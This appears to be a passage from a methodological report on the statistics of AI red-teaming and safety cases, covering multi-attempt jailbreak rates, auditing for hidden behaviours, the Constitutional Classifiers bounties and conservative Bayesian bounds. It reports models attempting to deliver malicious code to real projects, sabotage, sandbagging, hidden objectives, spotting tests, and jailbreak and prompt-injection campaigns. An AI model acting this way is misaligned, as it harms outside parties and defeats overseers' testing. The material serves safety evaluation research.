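An attacker can try more than once, so some developers report the share of scenarios in which at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) reports 4.7% at one attempt, 33.6% at ten and 63% at a hundred. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, the rates at ten and a hundred attempts would be 38% and 99% (1 − 0.953ᵏ).

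The gap probably arises because some scenarios are much more vulnerable than others. If each attempt in a scenario succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ, and the reported rate is the average of this over all scenarios. In easy scenarios, an attack succeeds within the first few attempts and further attempts add nothing to the rate, while in hard ones hundreds of attempts may fail. The reported rate is therefore lower than it would be if every scenario had the average *p*.

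The figures closely fit even a crude version of this explanation, in which attackers have a 7.5% chance of success per attempt in 63% of scenarios and no chance in the rest.

| Attempts | Reported | All scenarios alike | 63% vulnerable, 37% immune |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38% | 34% |
| 100 | 63% | 99% | 63% |

Three figures can't establish that the scenarios divide like this, because attempts that repeat the same failing approach would also flatten the curve. They also don't show that any scenario is immune. If attackers had a 1-in-10,000 chance per attempt in the resistant 37%, the rates up to a hundred attempts would hardly change, but at 10,000 attempts the overall success rate would be about 86%. A novice working alone may never make that many attempts, but a large population of users easily could.

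The success rate on one attempt is a poor guide to the success rate over many. Chouldechova and colleagues tested 100 harmful prompts on two older Llama 2 models, taking 49 responses per prompt at each of many settings. The one-attempt success rate stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures, but the share of prompts with at least one success in 49 rose as the temperature increased. Many prompts became less likely to work on any one attempt, while others went from practically no chance to a small one, which adds up over 49 attempts.

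A developer that has tested its intervals on single attempts can't assume that they also work for success within a hundred attempts. When Qiu applied the design-effect correction to success within 16 attempts, the intervals contained the true rate only 85% of the time with problems from 20 templates and 76% of the time with problems from ten.

### When two rates are comparable

Suppose the developer updates its safeguards and the measured success rate per goal falls from 4% to 2%. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that such a comparison is between two underlying probabilities, which the measured rates only estimate. The comparison is meaningful if two conditions hold.

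They call the first conceptual coherence, which means it makes sense to compare the underlying probabilities. To check this, someone has to write down what counts as a success, what range of goals the test represents, what resources and information the attacker has, and how attempts add up to a success on a goal. Their analogy is a medical trial that compares two-year survival under a new treatment with three-year survival under the old one, which would be unfair no matter how many patients took part.

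The earlier comparison between the best of 392 responses and a single response had much the same flaw. To see how much repetition alone can achieve, Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 plain requests to one of the Llama 2 models, 50 times each at a high temperature, and got at least one success on 83% of them. An earlier study had reported 88% for the best of 17 specialised attack methods on the same model. The two studies used different judges, so even these figures aren't strictly comparable, but if a method scores only slightly higher than repetition, most of its score may come from the number of tries.

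The second condition is measurement validity, which requires each rate to accurately measure the probability it stands for. This can fail even when the judge is equally accurate on both systems. In a worked example from the same paper, two systems each fail 50% of the time and the judge classifies 80% of each system's responses correctly, but it makes different kinds of mistakes on each, so the measured rates average 46% and 60%. The goals can also be invalid. In one set of ten supposedly forbidden political requests, only one had an answer that would clearly break the provider's policy, so a success rate above 80% in that category is weak evidence about safety.

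Gros and Gleave's experiment comes close to meeting both conditions. They gave every prompt layout the same attackers, number of seeds and search budget, and ran a new search against each layout. Reusing old attacks would have favoured whichever layout those attacks weren't designed for. Moving the untrusted text into a simulated tool result raised the success rate against GPT-5.4 on maths grading by 32 points (95% interval 13 to 50), although they had expected this to lower the rate. They excluded one model's results on another task because it often answered in a format that the scoring program couldn't read. The share of readable answers varied from 32% to 72% between layouts, so the scores partly measured formatting.

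The developer should likewise repeat the whole search after updating its safeguards, and run both versions on the same goals. The mix of easy and hard goals then affects both rates alike, which usually makes the estimated difference more precise. *Don't Pass@k* advises declaring a difference only when the two intervals don't overlap. Two intervals can overlap even when the data show a clear difference, so this rule is cautious for claiming an improvement but poor for ruling out a decline.

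### Turning one incident into a rate

Sometimes the evidence starts with a single event. In July 2026, during an AISI test of hacking ability, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. The event showed that the model could attempt this, but not how often it would.

AISI's *Incident Report* gives the first run totals. AISI ran the challenge 122 times with seven models, and in ten runs an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, but many of them belonged to one sustained effort by one agent, so the run is again the better unit. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that nine of the ten runs were with Mythos 5, which was run 43 times in total. That is a rate of 21% for Mythos 5, with a Wilson interval from 11% to 35%.

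Even that interval is probably too narrow, because the runs weren't independent. One agent left public messages and accounts behind, and agents in later runs found and used them. In a number of runs, a mistake in the instructions also led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the task without going beyond its limits. The 21% comes from unusual conditions and may not apply to any others.

In October, AISI (2026) published a follow-up investigation. For the technical report, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the incident in simulation. They took a summary of the original run from just before the model submitted the code, and let the model continue from there for up to 50 turns. They also added between 0 and 16 pieces of information suggesting that the project's maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. They ran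 25 replays at each of nine levels of this information, for a total of 225 per model.

With all 16 additions, Mythos 5 continued the attack, or prepared to, in 25 of 25 replays (Wilson interval 87% to 100%). When the summary also contained an explicit instruction not to attack, the model continued in 3 of 25, or 12% (4% to 30%). These rates describe what the model does once it is about to attack, but don't measure how often it reaches that point. All the replays start from the same run, so adding more would make the estimates for that situation more precise but give no information about others.

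To cover more situations, Järviniemi and colleagues had an automated pipeline write 100 scenarios and ran each one two to five times per model. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outside party in 60% of 500 runs. The margin of error on that rate is between about 4 and 10 points. It would be about 4 points if the five repetitions of each scenario were independent, and about 10 if they always came out the same, because there would then in effect be only 100 observations.

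The 60% doesn't contradict the original 21%. Every simulated run began with a summary of failed attempts at the task, but not all of the original runs did, and the two investigations counted different actions. The rates for other models are also hard to compare. GPT-6 Astra's rate was 32%, but in 89% of its runs it stated in its reasoning that the results of its actions were fabricated. Claude Opus 4.8's rate was 8%, but 153 of its 200 runs filled the context window before they reached the turn limit, so longer runs might have produced more attacks.

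Later Anthropic models did much better, with rates of 1% for Claude Opus 5, 0.3% for Mythos 5.1 and zero for Opus 5.5. But these models also suspected they were in an alignment test far more often than Mythos 5, which did so in only 2% of its runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore say they can't confidently attribute the improvement to better alignment. They recommend taking bad behaviour seriously even when a model says it is in a simulation, because Mythos 5 had said the same about the real people it targeted in July.

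## How much a clean result should raise confidence

Suppose the developer fixes the holes its earlier runs exposed and then repeats the exercise five times. It checks every apparent success by hand, and none is real. The developer should now be more confident in its safeguards. How much more depends on how often the same five runs would have produced no real successes if the safeguards still had a serious hole.

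The likelihood ratio measures this. It is the probability of a result *E* if a claim *C* is true, divided by the probability of the same result if the claim is false (written ¬*C*). Bayes' rule multiplies the odds of the claim by this ratio:

odds after = odds before × *P*(*E* | *C*) / *P*(*E* | ¬*C*)

A probability of 50% corresponds to odds of 1, and 90% to odds of 9. A likelihood ratio of 1 leaves confidence unchanged, while a ratio of 10 raises it from 50% to 91%.

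### From the measured claim to the useful one

Assurance 2.0 is a stricter version of the claims, arguments and evidence approach. In *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2022) recommend bringing evidence into a safety case in two steps, first from the evidence to a claim about what was measured (the measured claim), then from that claim to one about what the measurement means for safety (the useful claim). The developer's measured claim is that five runs of a particular attacker, with 200 goals and up to 50 attempts at each, produced no verified failure. Its useful claim is that the safeguards have no vulnerability that a persistent novice could find. The developer can establish the measured claim almost completely from the logs. Nearly all the doubt is in the step to the useful claim, and a developer that cites the test report as direct support for the useful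 claim obscures that doubt.

To judge whether evidence is strong enough to support the useful claim, Bloomfield and Rushby borrow confirmation measures from philosophy. These compare confidence with and without the evidence, because a high *P*(*C* | *E*) may only mean that confidence was high to begin with. Four of the measures are:

- Keynes (1921): log [*P*(*C* | *E*) / *P*(*C*)]
- Eells (1982): *P*(*C* | *E*) − *P*(*C*)
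- Good (Second World War): log [*P*(*E* | *C*) / *P*(*E* | ¬*C*)]
- Kemeny and Oppenheim (1952): [*P*(*E* | *C*) − *P*(*E* | ¬*C*)] / [*P*(*E* | *C*) + *P*(*E* | ¬*C*)]

Good's measure is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, *L*. Kemeny and Oppenheim's measure, (*L* − 1)/(*L* + 1), puts the same information on a scale from −1 to 1.

Bloomfield and Rushby don't insist on one measure, because they expect the measures to agree when the evidence is strong. For red-team results, the choice of measure can matter. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 12.9 moves a 50% prior to 93% and a 95% prior to 99.6%. Eells's measure is 0.43 for the 50% prior and 0.05 for the 95% prior. For both priors, Good's measure is 1.11 (in base 10) and Kemeny and Oppenheim's is 0.86. A developer and a sceptical regulator with different priors can therefore agree on the value of Good's measure if they agree on how likely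 the runs were to miss a hole.

In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) applied the method to part of a safety case about cyberattacks. They point out that Assurance 2.0 sets no threshold for sufficient weight and doesn't explain how experts should arrive at the two probabilities. For a red-team result, *P*(*E* | *C*) is 1, because if there is no hole, every run comes back clean once someone has removed the false alarms. Experts still have to estimate the probability that every run would miss an existing hole.

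### The chance that every run misses

Let *d* be the probability that a single run detects the hole. If the runs are independent, *k* of them all miss it with probability (1 − *d*)ᵏ, so *k* clean runs give a likelihood ratio of 1/(1 − *d*)ᵏ in favor of there being no hole. With *d* = 0.4 and five runs, all five miss 7.8% of the time. The ratio is about 12.9, which raises confidence that there is no hole from 50% to 93%.

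Now suppose there is a probability *b* that the attacker has a blind spot for this hole and would miss it in every run. The likelihood ratio becomes

1 / [*b* + (1 − *b*)(1 − *d*)ᵏ]

With *b* = 0.2, five clean runs give a ratio of only 3.8. This is partly because the average chance of detection falls from 40% to 32%, but five independent runs at 32% would still give a ratio of 6.9, and more runs would keep raising it. With a shared blind spot, the ratio can never exceed 1/*b*, or 5 here.

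| Result | Likelihood ratio | From 10% | From 50% | From 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One clean run | 1.7 | 16% | 63% | 94% |
| Five clean runs, independent | 12.9 | 59% | 93% | 99% |
| Five clean runs, possible blind spot | 3.8 | 30% | 79% | 97% |
| Unlimited clean runs, possible blind spot | 5 | 36% | 83% | 98% |

Reliability theory has its own treatment of correlated tests, but the simple model is enough to show where extra effort should go. Bloomfield and Rushby derive a formula for what a second piece of evidence adds to the first:

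*P*(*C* | *E*₂ ∧ *E*₁) / *P*(*C* | *E*₁) = *P*(*E*₂ | *C* ∧ *E*₁) / *P*(*E*₂ | *E*₁)

New evidence raises confidence most when it would be unlikely given the old evidence alone, but likely if the claim is also true. After five clean runs in the blind-spot example, a sixth has a 98% chance of being clean, so a clean result raises confidence only from 79% to 81%. If the developer instead uses a different attacker that is just as good, with an independent 20% chance of a blind spot, one clean run raises confidence to 85%. That is higher than any number of further clean runs with the original attacker could raise it. In practice, two attackers built on similar models will probably share some blind spots, so the gain would be smaller.

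### Runs missing from the safety case

A clean result is much weaker evidence if the developer chooses which runs to report. Suppose the developer runs the exercise five times, gets some clean runs and some failures, and cites one clean run in its safety case. With *d* = 0.4, a system with a hole would produce at least one clean run out of five 99% of the time (1 − 0.4⁵). The likelihood ratio is about 1.01, so a reader who knew how the run was picked would learn almost nothing from it. The ratio would have been 1.7 if the developer had planned a single run and reported it regardless of the outcome.

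Bloomfield and Rushby give an example of this kind of selection. During the Second World War, the US Army Air Force wanted to know where to add armour to its planes. Those that returned had 1.73 bullet holes per square foot in the fuselage and 1.11 in the engine, which seemed to favour armouring the fuselage. The statistician Abraham Wald realised that the figures came only from planes that had survived. Planes with heavy engine damage hadn't come back, so the armour should go on the engine.

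Developers can select runs without meaning to mislead anyone. They might look harder for technical faults in runs that found something, or patch the system after each failure and rerun the test until it comes back clean. Even if the patches do nothing, a run will eventually come back clean by chance. A safety case can guard against this by listing every run, explaining any exclusions, and counting only runs done after the last patch, with the number of runs set in advance.

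### Measuring detection with planted flaws

To estimate *d*, someone has to run the search on systems known to have a flaw. In Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked teams who didn't know the objective to investigate. Three of the four teams found it. People can do such a test only once, because afterwards they know the answer, but researchers can rerun AI agents with no memory of earlier attempts as often as they like.

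*Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025), also from Anthropic, gave an AI investigator the same challenge. The investigator succeeded in 13% of runs, and pooling the findings of many parallel runs raised this to 42%. Four independent runs at 13% would include at least one success 43% of the time (1 − 0.87⁴), so pooling many runs did only about as well as four independent runs would. The runs may have shared blind spots, or the agent that combined them may have overlooked some correct answers.

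Another agent in the same project held hundreds of conversations in parallel and found 7 of 10 planted behaviours, although a person had to review its transcripts. The Wilson interval for 7 out of 10 runs from 40% to 89%. A clean result from this agent could therefore have a likelihood ratio between 1.7 and 9, even if the planted behaviours were perfectly representative.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is a much larger test, with 56 models that each have one of 14 hidden behaviours and extra training not to confess to it. An AI investigator examined every model 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses at the end of each run, and the run counted as a success if any guess was right. The success rate was 35.5% with ordinary chat and 58.0% with the best additional tool.

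These averages overstate the value of repeated clean runs. With ordinary chat, the investigator found one behaviour, a tendency to withhold information from users who might harm animals, in 60 of 64 runs, but it detected one model's bias against AI regulation in only 1 of 16. Suppose for illustration that a third of flaws are as easy to find as the first and the rest are as hard as the second. The average detection probability is then about 35%. A developer who treated every flaw as average would give five clean runs a likelihood ratio of about 9, but the correct figure is 2.1. The first clean run has a ratio of 1.5 and nearly rules out the easy flaws. Each later run has a ratio of at most 1.1, because any remaining flaw is almost certainly one that the investigator rarely finds.

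AuditBench also provides evidence that different search methods complement each other. When Sheshadri and colleagues gave the investigator transcripts from Petri, its success rate across all models fell slightly, to 30.9%. But it identified excessive deference to users in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17, and the animal welfare behaviour in 37, down from 60. If a flaw is equally likely to be either of these two, and misses are otherwise independent, the likelihood ratio is 3.7 for two clean runs with ordinary chat, 6.5 for two with Petri, and 6.9 for one of each. The figure for two runs with Petri is also too high, because all runs on a given model used the same set of Petri transcripts.

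Because the investigator always makes ten guesses, it would report flaws in a harmless model too. AuditBench therefore measures how often the investigator finds a real flaw, but not how often it would correctly clear a model without one. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) tested both on a small scale, using three models trained to sabotage Anthropic's work and two benign ones. A human auditor working with an automated agent identified all five correctly. In the agent's overall report and scores alone, only one of the three saboteurs stood out.

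The agent nearly always flagged the sabotage in its summaries of individual conversations, but lost the evidence when it condensed about 2,100 conversations per audit into one report, partly because even the benign models misbehaved a fair amount. A developer could get a clean result in the same way, so it should measure *d* for the whole process, including whoever or whatever reads the transcripts.

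It isn't clear whether planted flaws are easier or harder to find than real ones. Sheshadri and colleagues note that the narrow training used to plant them leaves recognisable traces inside a model, which may make them easier to find. Planting can also have accidental side effects. An error in some of AuditBench's training data made models write the user's next message as well as their own, in the worst case in 66% of responses to a set of test prompts. Sheshadri and colleagues corrected the data, retrained the models and repeated the experiments.

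A planted flaw may be too weak for anyone to find. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) reports that only 7 of 13 AuditBench models passed a check for whether they showed their planted behaviour. To pass, a model had to show the behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than an unaltered Qwen model. If an investigator misses a behaviour that the model barely shows, that is little evidence of whether they would miss a strong one.

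The flaws that matter most may also be harder to find than the average planted one. Another agent in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* writes tests for a behaviour that researchers describe to it in advance, and 88% of its tests distinguished models with the behaviour from models without it. According to VentureBeat's *Anthropic unveils auditing agents to test for AI misalignment*, the agent struggled with subtle behaviours such as research sandbagging (deliberately doing research badly), even though it had been told what to look for. Treutlein and colleagues tested only saboteurs that had no training in concealment. If a model tries to hide its misbehaviour, the probability of detection is likely to be lower than in any of these experiments.

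Most of this work concerns hidden behaviour in models, whereas the developer in the example is worried about holes in its safeguards. Erdem's experiment with known software flaws is closer to the developer's situation, but its target was designed to be vulnerable. The developer could reopen holes it has already patched and count how often its attacker finds them. This would be a useful check, but it would probably overstate the attacker's chance of finding holes that nobody has found yet, because the patched holes were all ones that someone managed to find.

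### What an unverified finding is worth

So far the developer has checked every alert. If it doesn't, the value of a finding depends on the judge and on how common real successes are. *Agentic Security* (2026) describes a red-team tool that reported a large number of successful attacks, most of which turned out to be refusals that quoted the dangerous phrase. Let *π* be the share of attempts that really succeed and Λ the judge's likelihood ratio, meaning the share of real successes it flags divided by the share of harmless responses it flags. The chance that a flagged response is a real success is then

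ΩΛ / (1 + ΩΛ), where Ω = *π* / (1 − *π*)

*Agentic Security* estimates that the simple pattern-matching judges that come with most tools flag about 90% of real successes and 30% of harmless responses, so Λ is 3. If 1% of attempts succeed, only about 3% of the flagged responses are real successes. With the better judge from the earlier example, which wrongly flags 2% of harmless responses, Λ is 45 and 31% of the flagged responses are real successes.

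People tend to overestimate how probable something is after a test supports it. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a standard puzzle about a disease that affects 1% of people and a test that catches every case but gives a positive result for 10% of healthy people. Someone who tests positive has about a 9% chance of being ill, but the average answer is 85%. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that people are judging how much the test raises the probability, which is a lot, rather than the resulting probability.

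Several unverified findings aren't necessarily much stronger evidence of a real failure than one. If 80% of findings were false alarms and the errors were independent, a run with 16 findings would contain at least one real failure 97% of the time. Yet in *Large Empirical Case Study*, where the false alarm rate was about 80%, one run with 16 findings contained no verified attack, presumably because the detector kept making the same mistake.

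If nobody checks a false alarm, the developer also loses the evidence that a clean run would have provided. Suppose 80% of runs raise a false alarm even on a safe system, and each run has a 40% chance of finding a hole if there is one. A run on a system with a hole then raises an alert 88% of the time, so an alert multiplies the odds of a hole by only 1.1. Checking the alert gives much stronger evidence, because it leaves the developer with either a proven failure or a clean run.

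### The Constitutional Classifiers episode

Anthropic's tests of its Constitutional Classifiers, which are models that screen another model's inputs and outputs, illustrate these problems. Anthropic wanted to know whether anyone could find a universal jailbreak, a single way of prompting the guarded model that gets detailed answers to nearly all dangerous questions in a field. The testers were mostly people, but the same reasoning applies to automated attackers.

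*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a bounty of up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak of a prototype. An estimated 183 active participants spent about 4,720 hours (90% interval 3,242 to 7,417) trying to get the prototype to answer ten questions. None of their 113 reports answered all ten with even half the detail of an unguarded model.

Anthropic then invited the public to attack a revised system for a week in February 2025. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours trying to get the system to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. The result would have been clean if the trial had ended after five days, because nobody had succeeded on all eight questions by then. Four participants did so in the last two days, and Anthropic judged one of their methods to be a universal jailbreak and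 another to be borderline.

The public trial shows that a clean result for one version of a system is weak support for the next. It doesn't prove that the bounty hunters had missed a hole in the prototype, because the two systems were quite different. The prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which made it impractical, while the revised design used smaller classifiers and increased refusals by only 0.38 percentage points. Participants in the public trial also got feedback on their progress from an automatic grader, whereas bounty hunters mostly got one retry after feedback on their first submission. Automated tests had given little warning of the trial's outcome, since the revised design had blocked over 95% of 10,000 synthetic attacks.

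The two exercises give a rough estimate of how much the prototype's clean result should raise confidence. Suppose that an unsound prototype would have been as easy to break as the revised system, which yielded one universal jailbreak per 3,700 hours. In 4,720 hours, the bounty hunters would then have found about 1.3 on average, and none 28% of the time. The likelihood ratio is therefore about 3.6, enough to raise a 50% prior to 78%. Uncertainty in the hours alone puts the ratio between 2.4 and 7.4. Counting all four participants who answered every question, instead of only the one with a clearly universal method, would raise it to about 160. These figures assume that an hour of effort was equally effective in both exercises, which is doubtful, but they show that the ratio depends heavily on what counts as a failure.

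The definition was also disputed at the time. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) was disappointed that Anthropic had asked only for universal jailbreaks, since a method that worked on some of the questions would also reveal a worrying gap. Sharma and colleagues argue that a novice needs reliable help with most steps of a complex process, so partial success is much less dangerous. This is reasonable, but the argument belongs in the step from the measured claim to the useful one, where a reader can challenge it. Sharma and colleagues' reason for excluding one report belongs in the same step. The report exploited a fault in the deployment that let through up to 128 tokens (word fragments) after the classifier had flagged the output. Excluding it makes sense in a test of the classifier, but the safety case is about the whole system.

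A later result is more direct evidence of a blind spot because it concerns a single system. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) used another bounty to test a two-stage design that needs less compute. Participants made 569,000 queries and found five serious vulnerabilities, but no jailbreak that got answers to all eight questions. Expert red teamers outside the bounty nevertheless found universal jailbreaks for the same system, with considerable effort and the help of automated tools. They were a different group using different tools, though the original participants might have found these jailbreaks eventually with more hours.

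The final production version then went about 1,736 hours and 198,000 queries without a universal jailbreak. Testers had found four in an older system over 695,000 queries. At that rate, 198,000 queries would have produced none about 32% of the time, so the clean result has a likelihood ratio of roughly 3 against the new system being no better than the old one. Testers also found only one serious vulnerability in the new system, compared with 13 in the older one. At the older system's rate, they would have found one or none about 12% of the time. Cunningham and colleagues describe these as the strongest results of any system they evaluated. But the two-stage system had gone nearly three times as many queries without a universal jailbreak before the outside experts broke it.

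## Conservative bounds on the failure rate when tests may be correlated

A developer with a long record of clean tests may want to claim that, for example, fewer than 1 in 2,000 attacks get through its safeguards. The standard formula for such a claim treats the tests as independent, and a developer that applies it to red-team attempts will usually claim too much. Conservative Bayesian inference, a more cautious method, finds the lowest confidence in a claim that is consistent with what an assessor is willing to assert.

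### The 3/n rule

Suppose the system fails each test with the same probability *p*, independently of the other tests. The chance that it passes all *n* tests is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on the failure rate is the value of *p* at which this chance drops to 5%, which is about 3/*n* because −ln 0.05 is about 3. After 300 passed tests, the limit is about 1%. The approximation is poor when *n* is very small. For five passed tests, it gives 60%, but the exact limit is 45%.

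A system with a failure rate above the limit would have had less than a 5% chance of such a clean record. The probability that the failure rate is below the limit also depends on what the assessor believed beforehand, so it isn't necessarily 95%.

In February 2026, Fernando Irarrázaval gave an AI agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 an email address and a secret, and invited the public to try to make it leak the secret. Willison (2026) reports in *What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant* that nobody had succeeded after 6,000 attempts. The 3/*n* rule would put the success rate of attacks below 0.05%. Willison doesn't make this calculation, and warns that the failed attempts don't guarantee that a more sophisticated attack would fail.

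The attempts were far from independent. *What happens when you put an AI agent's email on Hacker News* (Irarrázaval, 2026) reports that the first 4,000 emails came from 1,600 senders, one of whom sent 20 variations in four minutes. If each sender's emails were similar enough to count as a single test, the upper bound on the failure rate for those 4,000 emails would be 0.19% instead of 0.075%. The agent's behavior also changed during the experiment. After a few hundred attacks it began to skip emails that looked repetitive, and around the 500th it wrote in its memory that it was probably the subject of a security exercise. If only the emails before that note resemble ordinary use, the upper bound is about 0.6%.

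Most of the attacks were single emails, and Irarrázaval thinks a patient attacker who exchanged 20 messages with the agent would be more dangerous. The experiment included few such attacks, so it provides very little evidence of how often they would succeed.

Real attackers also choose their inputs and can copy other people's best attacks, so the average success rate can be misleading even when it is accurate. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* describes a month-long competition in which participants made 1.8 million attacks on agents built on 22 models. Just over 60,000 attacks, or about 3%, succeeded. The organisers then built a benchmark from these attacks, which achieved success rates near 100% against every agent they tested.

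### The least favourable prior

To calculate the probability that the failure rate is below some bound, the assessor needs a prior distribution over all possible rates. Assessors often treat all rates as equally likely. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) argues that such a convenient prior adds unjustified assumptions. When tests produce few or no failures, the conclusion depends heavily on those assumptions.

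Conservative Bayesian inference asks the assessor for much less:

1. The assessor names the bound *b* that the safety case requires (in the previous section, *b* was the probability of a blind spot) and a stricter rate *ε*, such as the developer's engineering goal.
2. The assessor states a confidence *θ* that the true failure rate is at most *ε*, using evidence other than the tests.
3. Of all the priors that fit this statement, the assessor uses the one that gives the lowest confidence in the bound after *n* clean tests.

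That prior allows only two failure rates. It puts the probability *θ* exactly at *ε*, because a system with that rate is less likely to pass all the tests than one with any lower rate. It puts the remaining 1 − *θ* just above *b*. A rate below *b* would make the claim true, and a rate far above *b* would be easier for the tests to rule out. After *n* clean tests, confidence that the failure rate is within the bound is at least

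*θ*(1 − *ε*)ⁿ / [*θ*(1 − *ε*)ⁿ + (1 − *θ*)(1 − *b*)ⁿ]

With *θ* = 0.5, *ε* = 0.001 and *b* = 0.01, this comes to 71% after 100 clean tests and 94% after 300. Reaching 95% takes 326 tests, compared with 299 for the classical limit. An assessor who starts with 90% confidence in the stricter rate, *ε*, needs 83 tests, and one who starts with 10% needs 569.

The conservative method can therefore require less testing than the classical one. Zhao and colleagues calculate how far self-driving cars would have to travel without a fatality to show, with 95% confidence, that they are as safe as human drivers. The classical method requires 275 million miles. The conservative method requires 69 million if the assessor is already 90% confident that the cars are a hundred times safer than people, but 476 million if the assessor is only 10% confident of this. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems*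 (2021) suggests using the conservative method this way to reduce testing to a feasible amount.

The saving comes entirely from the prior confidence, which needs separate evidence. For cars, Zhao and colleagues suggest relying on simple safety subsystems that engineers can verify separately. An AI developer has less evidence to support its prior. If it bases *θ* on earlier red-team runs, it can't also count those runs in *n*.

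With the same *θ*, *ε* and *b*, and each run counted as one test, five clean runs raise confidence only from 50% to 51%. The same five runs raised it to 93% in the previous section, where the alternative was a hole that each run had a 40% chance of finding. Here the alternative is a system that fails in just over 1% of runs, so five runs would usually show no failures even if that alternative were true.

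The method was a response to a dispute over the Sizewell B nuclear reactor. In *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) recall that experts assessing the reactor in the early 1990s couldn't agree on whether its protection software would fail on fewer than 1 in 10,000 demands (events that require the software to act). Some reasoned that if they were fairly confident of a failure rate below 1 in 10,000, they could claim a rate below 1 in 1,000 and treat that as certain.

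Bishop and colleagues worked out when such reasoning is sound. If an assessor is 99% confident that the failure rate is at most 0.05%, the chance of failure on the next demand could still be as high as 1.05%, because the remaining 1% of probability could all fall on the system always failing. Fifty demands without a failure reduce this worst case to 0.057%. Even a short test therefore helps rule out terrible systems, though it does little to separate good ones from slightly inadequate ones.

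### When clean tests lower confidence

All of these calculations still treat the tests as independent. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, drop that assumption by using a model that Klotz published in 1973. It has two parameters. The first, *x*, is the overall chance that a test ends in failure, and the second, *λ*, is the chance that a failure comes straight after another failure. The probability of *n* clean tests is

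(1 − *x*) × [1 − (1 − *λ*)*x*/(1 − *x*)]ⁿ⁻¹

When *λ* equals *x*, the tests are independent and the chance of passing all *n* is (1 − *x*)ⁿ. When *λ* is larger, failures cluster, with long runs of passes between them. A system that fails 1% of tests has a 5% chance of passing 300 in a row if they are independent, but a 73% chance if *λ* is 0.9. If *λ* is 1, every test has the same outcome as the first, so the system has a 99% chance of passing them all, however many are run.

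The assessor now also states a probability *φ* that the tests are positively correlated. In the worst case, all of *φ* belongs to a system with a failure rate just above *b* and perfectly correlated tests. If the assessor sees no chance of negative correlation, and *φ* is no greater than 1 − *θ*, the lowest possible confidence after *n* clean tests is

*θ*(1 − *ε*)ⁿ / [*θ*(1 − *ε*)ⁿ + (1 − *θ* − *φ*)(1 − *b*)ⁿ + *φ*(1 − *b*)]

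The table continues the example with *θ* = 0.5 and *b* = 0.01. The last column uses *ε* = 0 instead of *ε* = 0.001, which means the assessor is 50% confident that the system never fails.

| Clean tests | Independent | *φ* = 0.05 | *φ* = 0.05, possibly fault-free |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 100 | 71% | 68% | 70% |
| 300 | 94% | 84% | 87% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 79% | 91% |
| 6,000 | over 99.9% | 2% | 91% |

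In the middle column, confidence peaks at about 85% after about 450 tests and then falls. A system that fails one test in a thousand would pass 6,000 independent tests 0.25% of the time, while a system with a failure rate just above 1% and perfectly correlated tests would pass them all 99% of the time. A clean record over 6,000 tests is therefore 400 times as probable for the bad system, which outweighs the assessor's initial 10-to-1 odds in favor of the good one.

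According to Salako and Zhao, an unreliable system might keep passing because the tests are unusually easy for it or because whoever judges the results is missing the failures. In red teaming, an attacker's blind spot or a judge that overlooks some harmful answers would have the same effect.

The decline also occurs with smooth priors, not only with priors concentrated on a few points. Salako and Zhao tried three smooth priors for a system that was required to fail on fewer than 1 in 10,000 demands, with a 5% chance of positive correlation. Confidence rose, peaked and fell towards zero with all three, though it took longer to fall for the assessor who had been most confident at the start. The possibility of negative correlation, where failures tend to alternate with clean results, made no visible difference, because a long clean record is evidence against it.

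If the system might be fault-free, confidence doesn't collapse, because a perfect system would also pass every test. In Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, it levels off at

*θ* / [*θ* + (1 − *b*)*φ*]

In one example, an assessor is 70% confident that a reactor protection system has no faults. With *φ* = 0.05, confidence levels off at about 93%. A shared blind spot limits the confidence that repeated red-team runs can provide in the same kind of way.

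Even a very small doubt about whether tests are independent can greatly raise the bound on the failure rate. Salako and Zhao consider a system that can't be fault-free and has passed 100,000 tests without a failure. An assessor who is sure the tests are independent can be 99% confident that the failure rate is below 0.0047%. An assessor who sees a 0.35% chance that the tests are positively correlated can be 99% confident only that it is below 10%, a bound about 2,000 times higher.

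A few failures among the passes can strengthen the case because they rule out perfect correlation, under which either every test would fail or none would. Confidence can then approach certainty after enough further clean tests, provided the assessor's prior doubts weren't too strong. A developer wouldn't want real failures for this purpose, but planted flaws can provide part of the same benefit. If the attacker finds a planted flaw and the judge recognises it, the clean runs can't all be due to a search or a judge that never works.

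### After a failure and a fix

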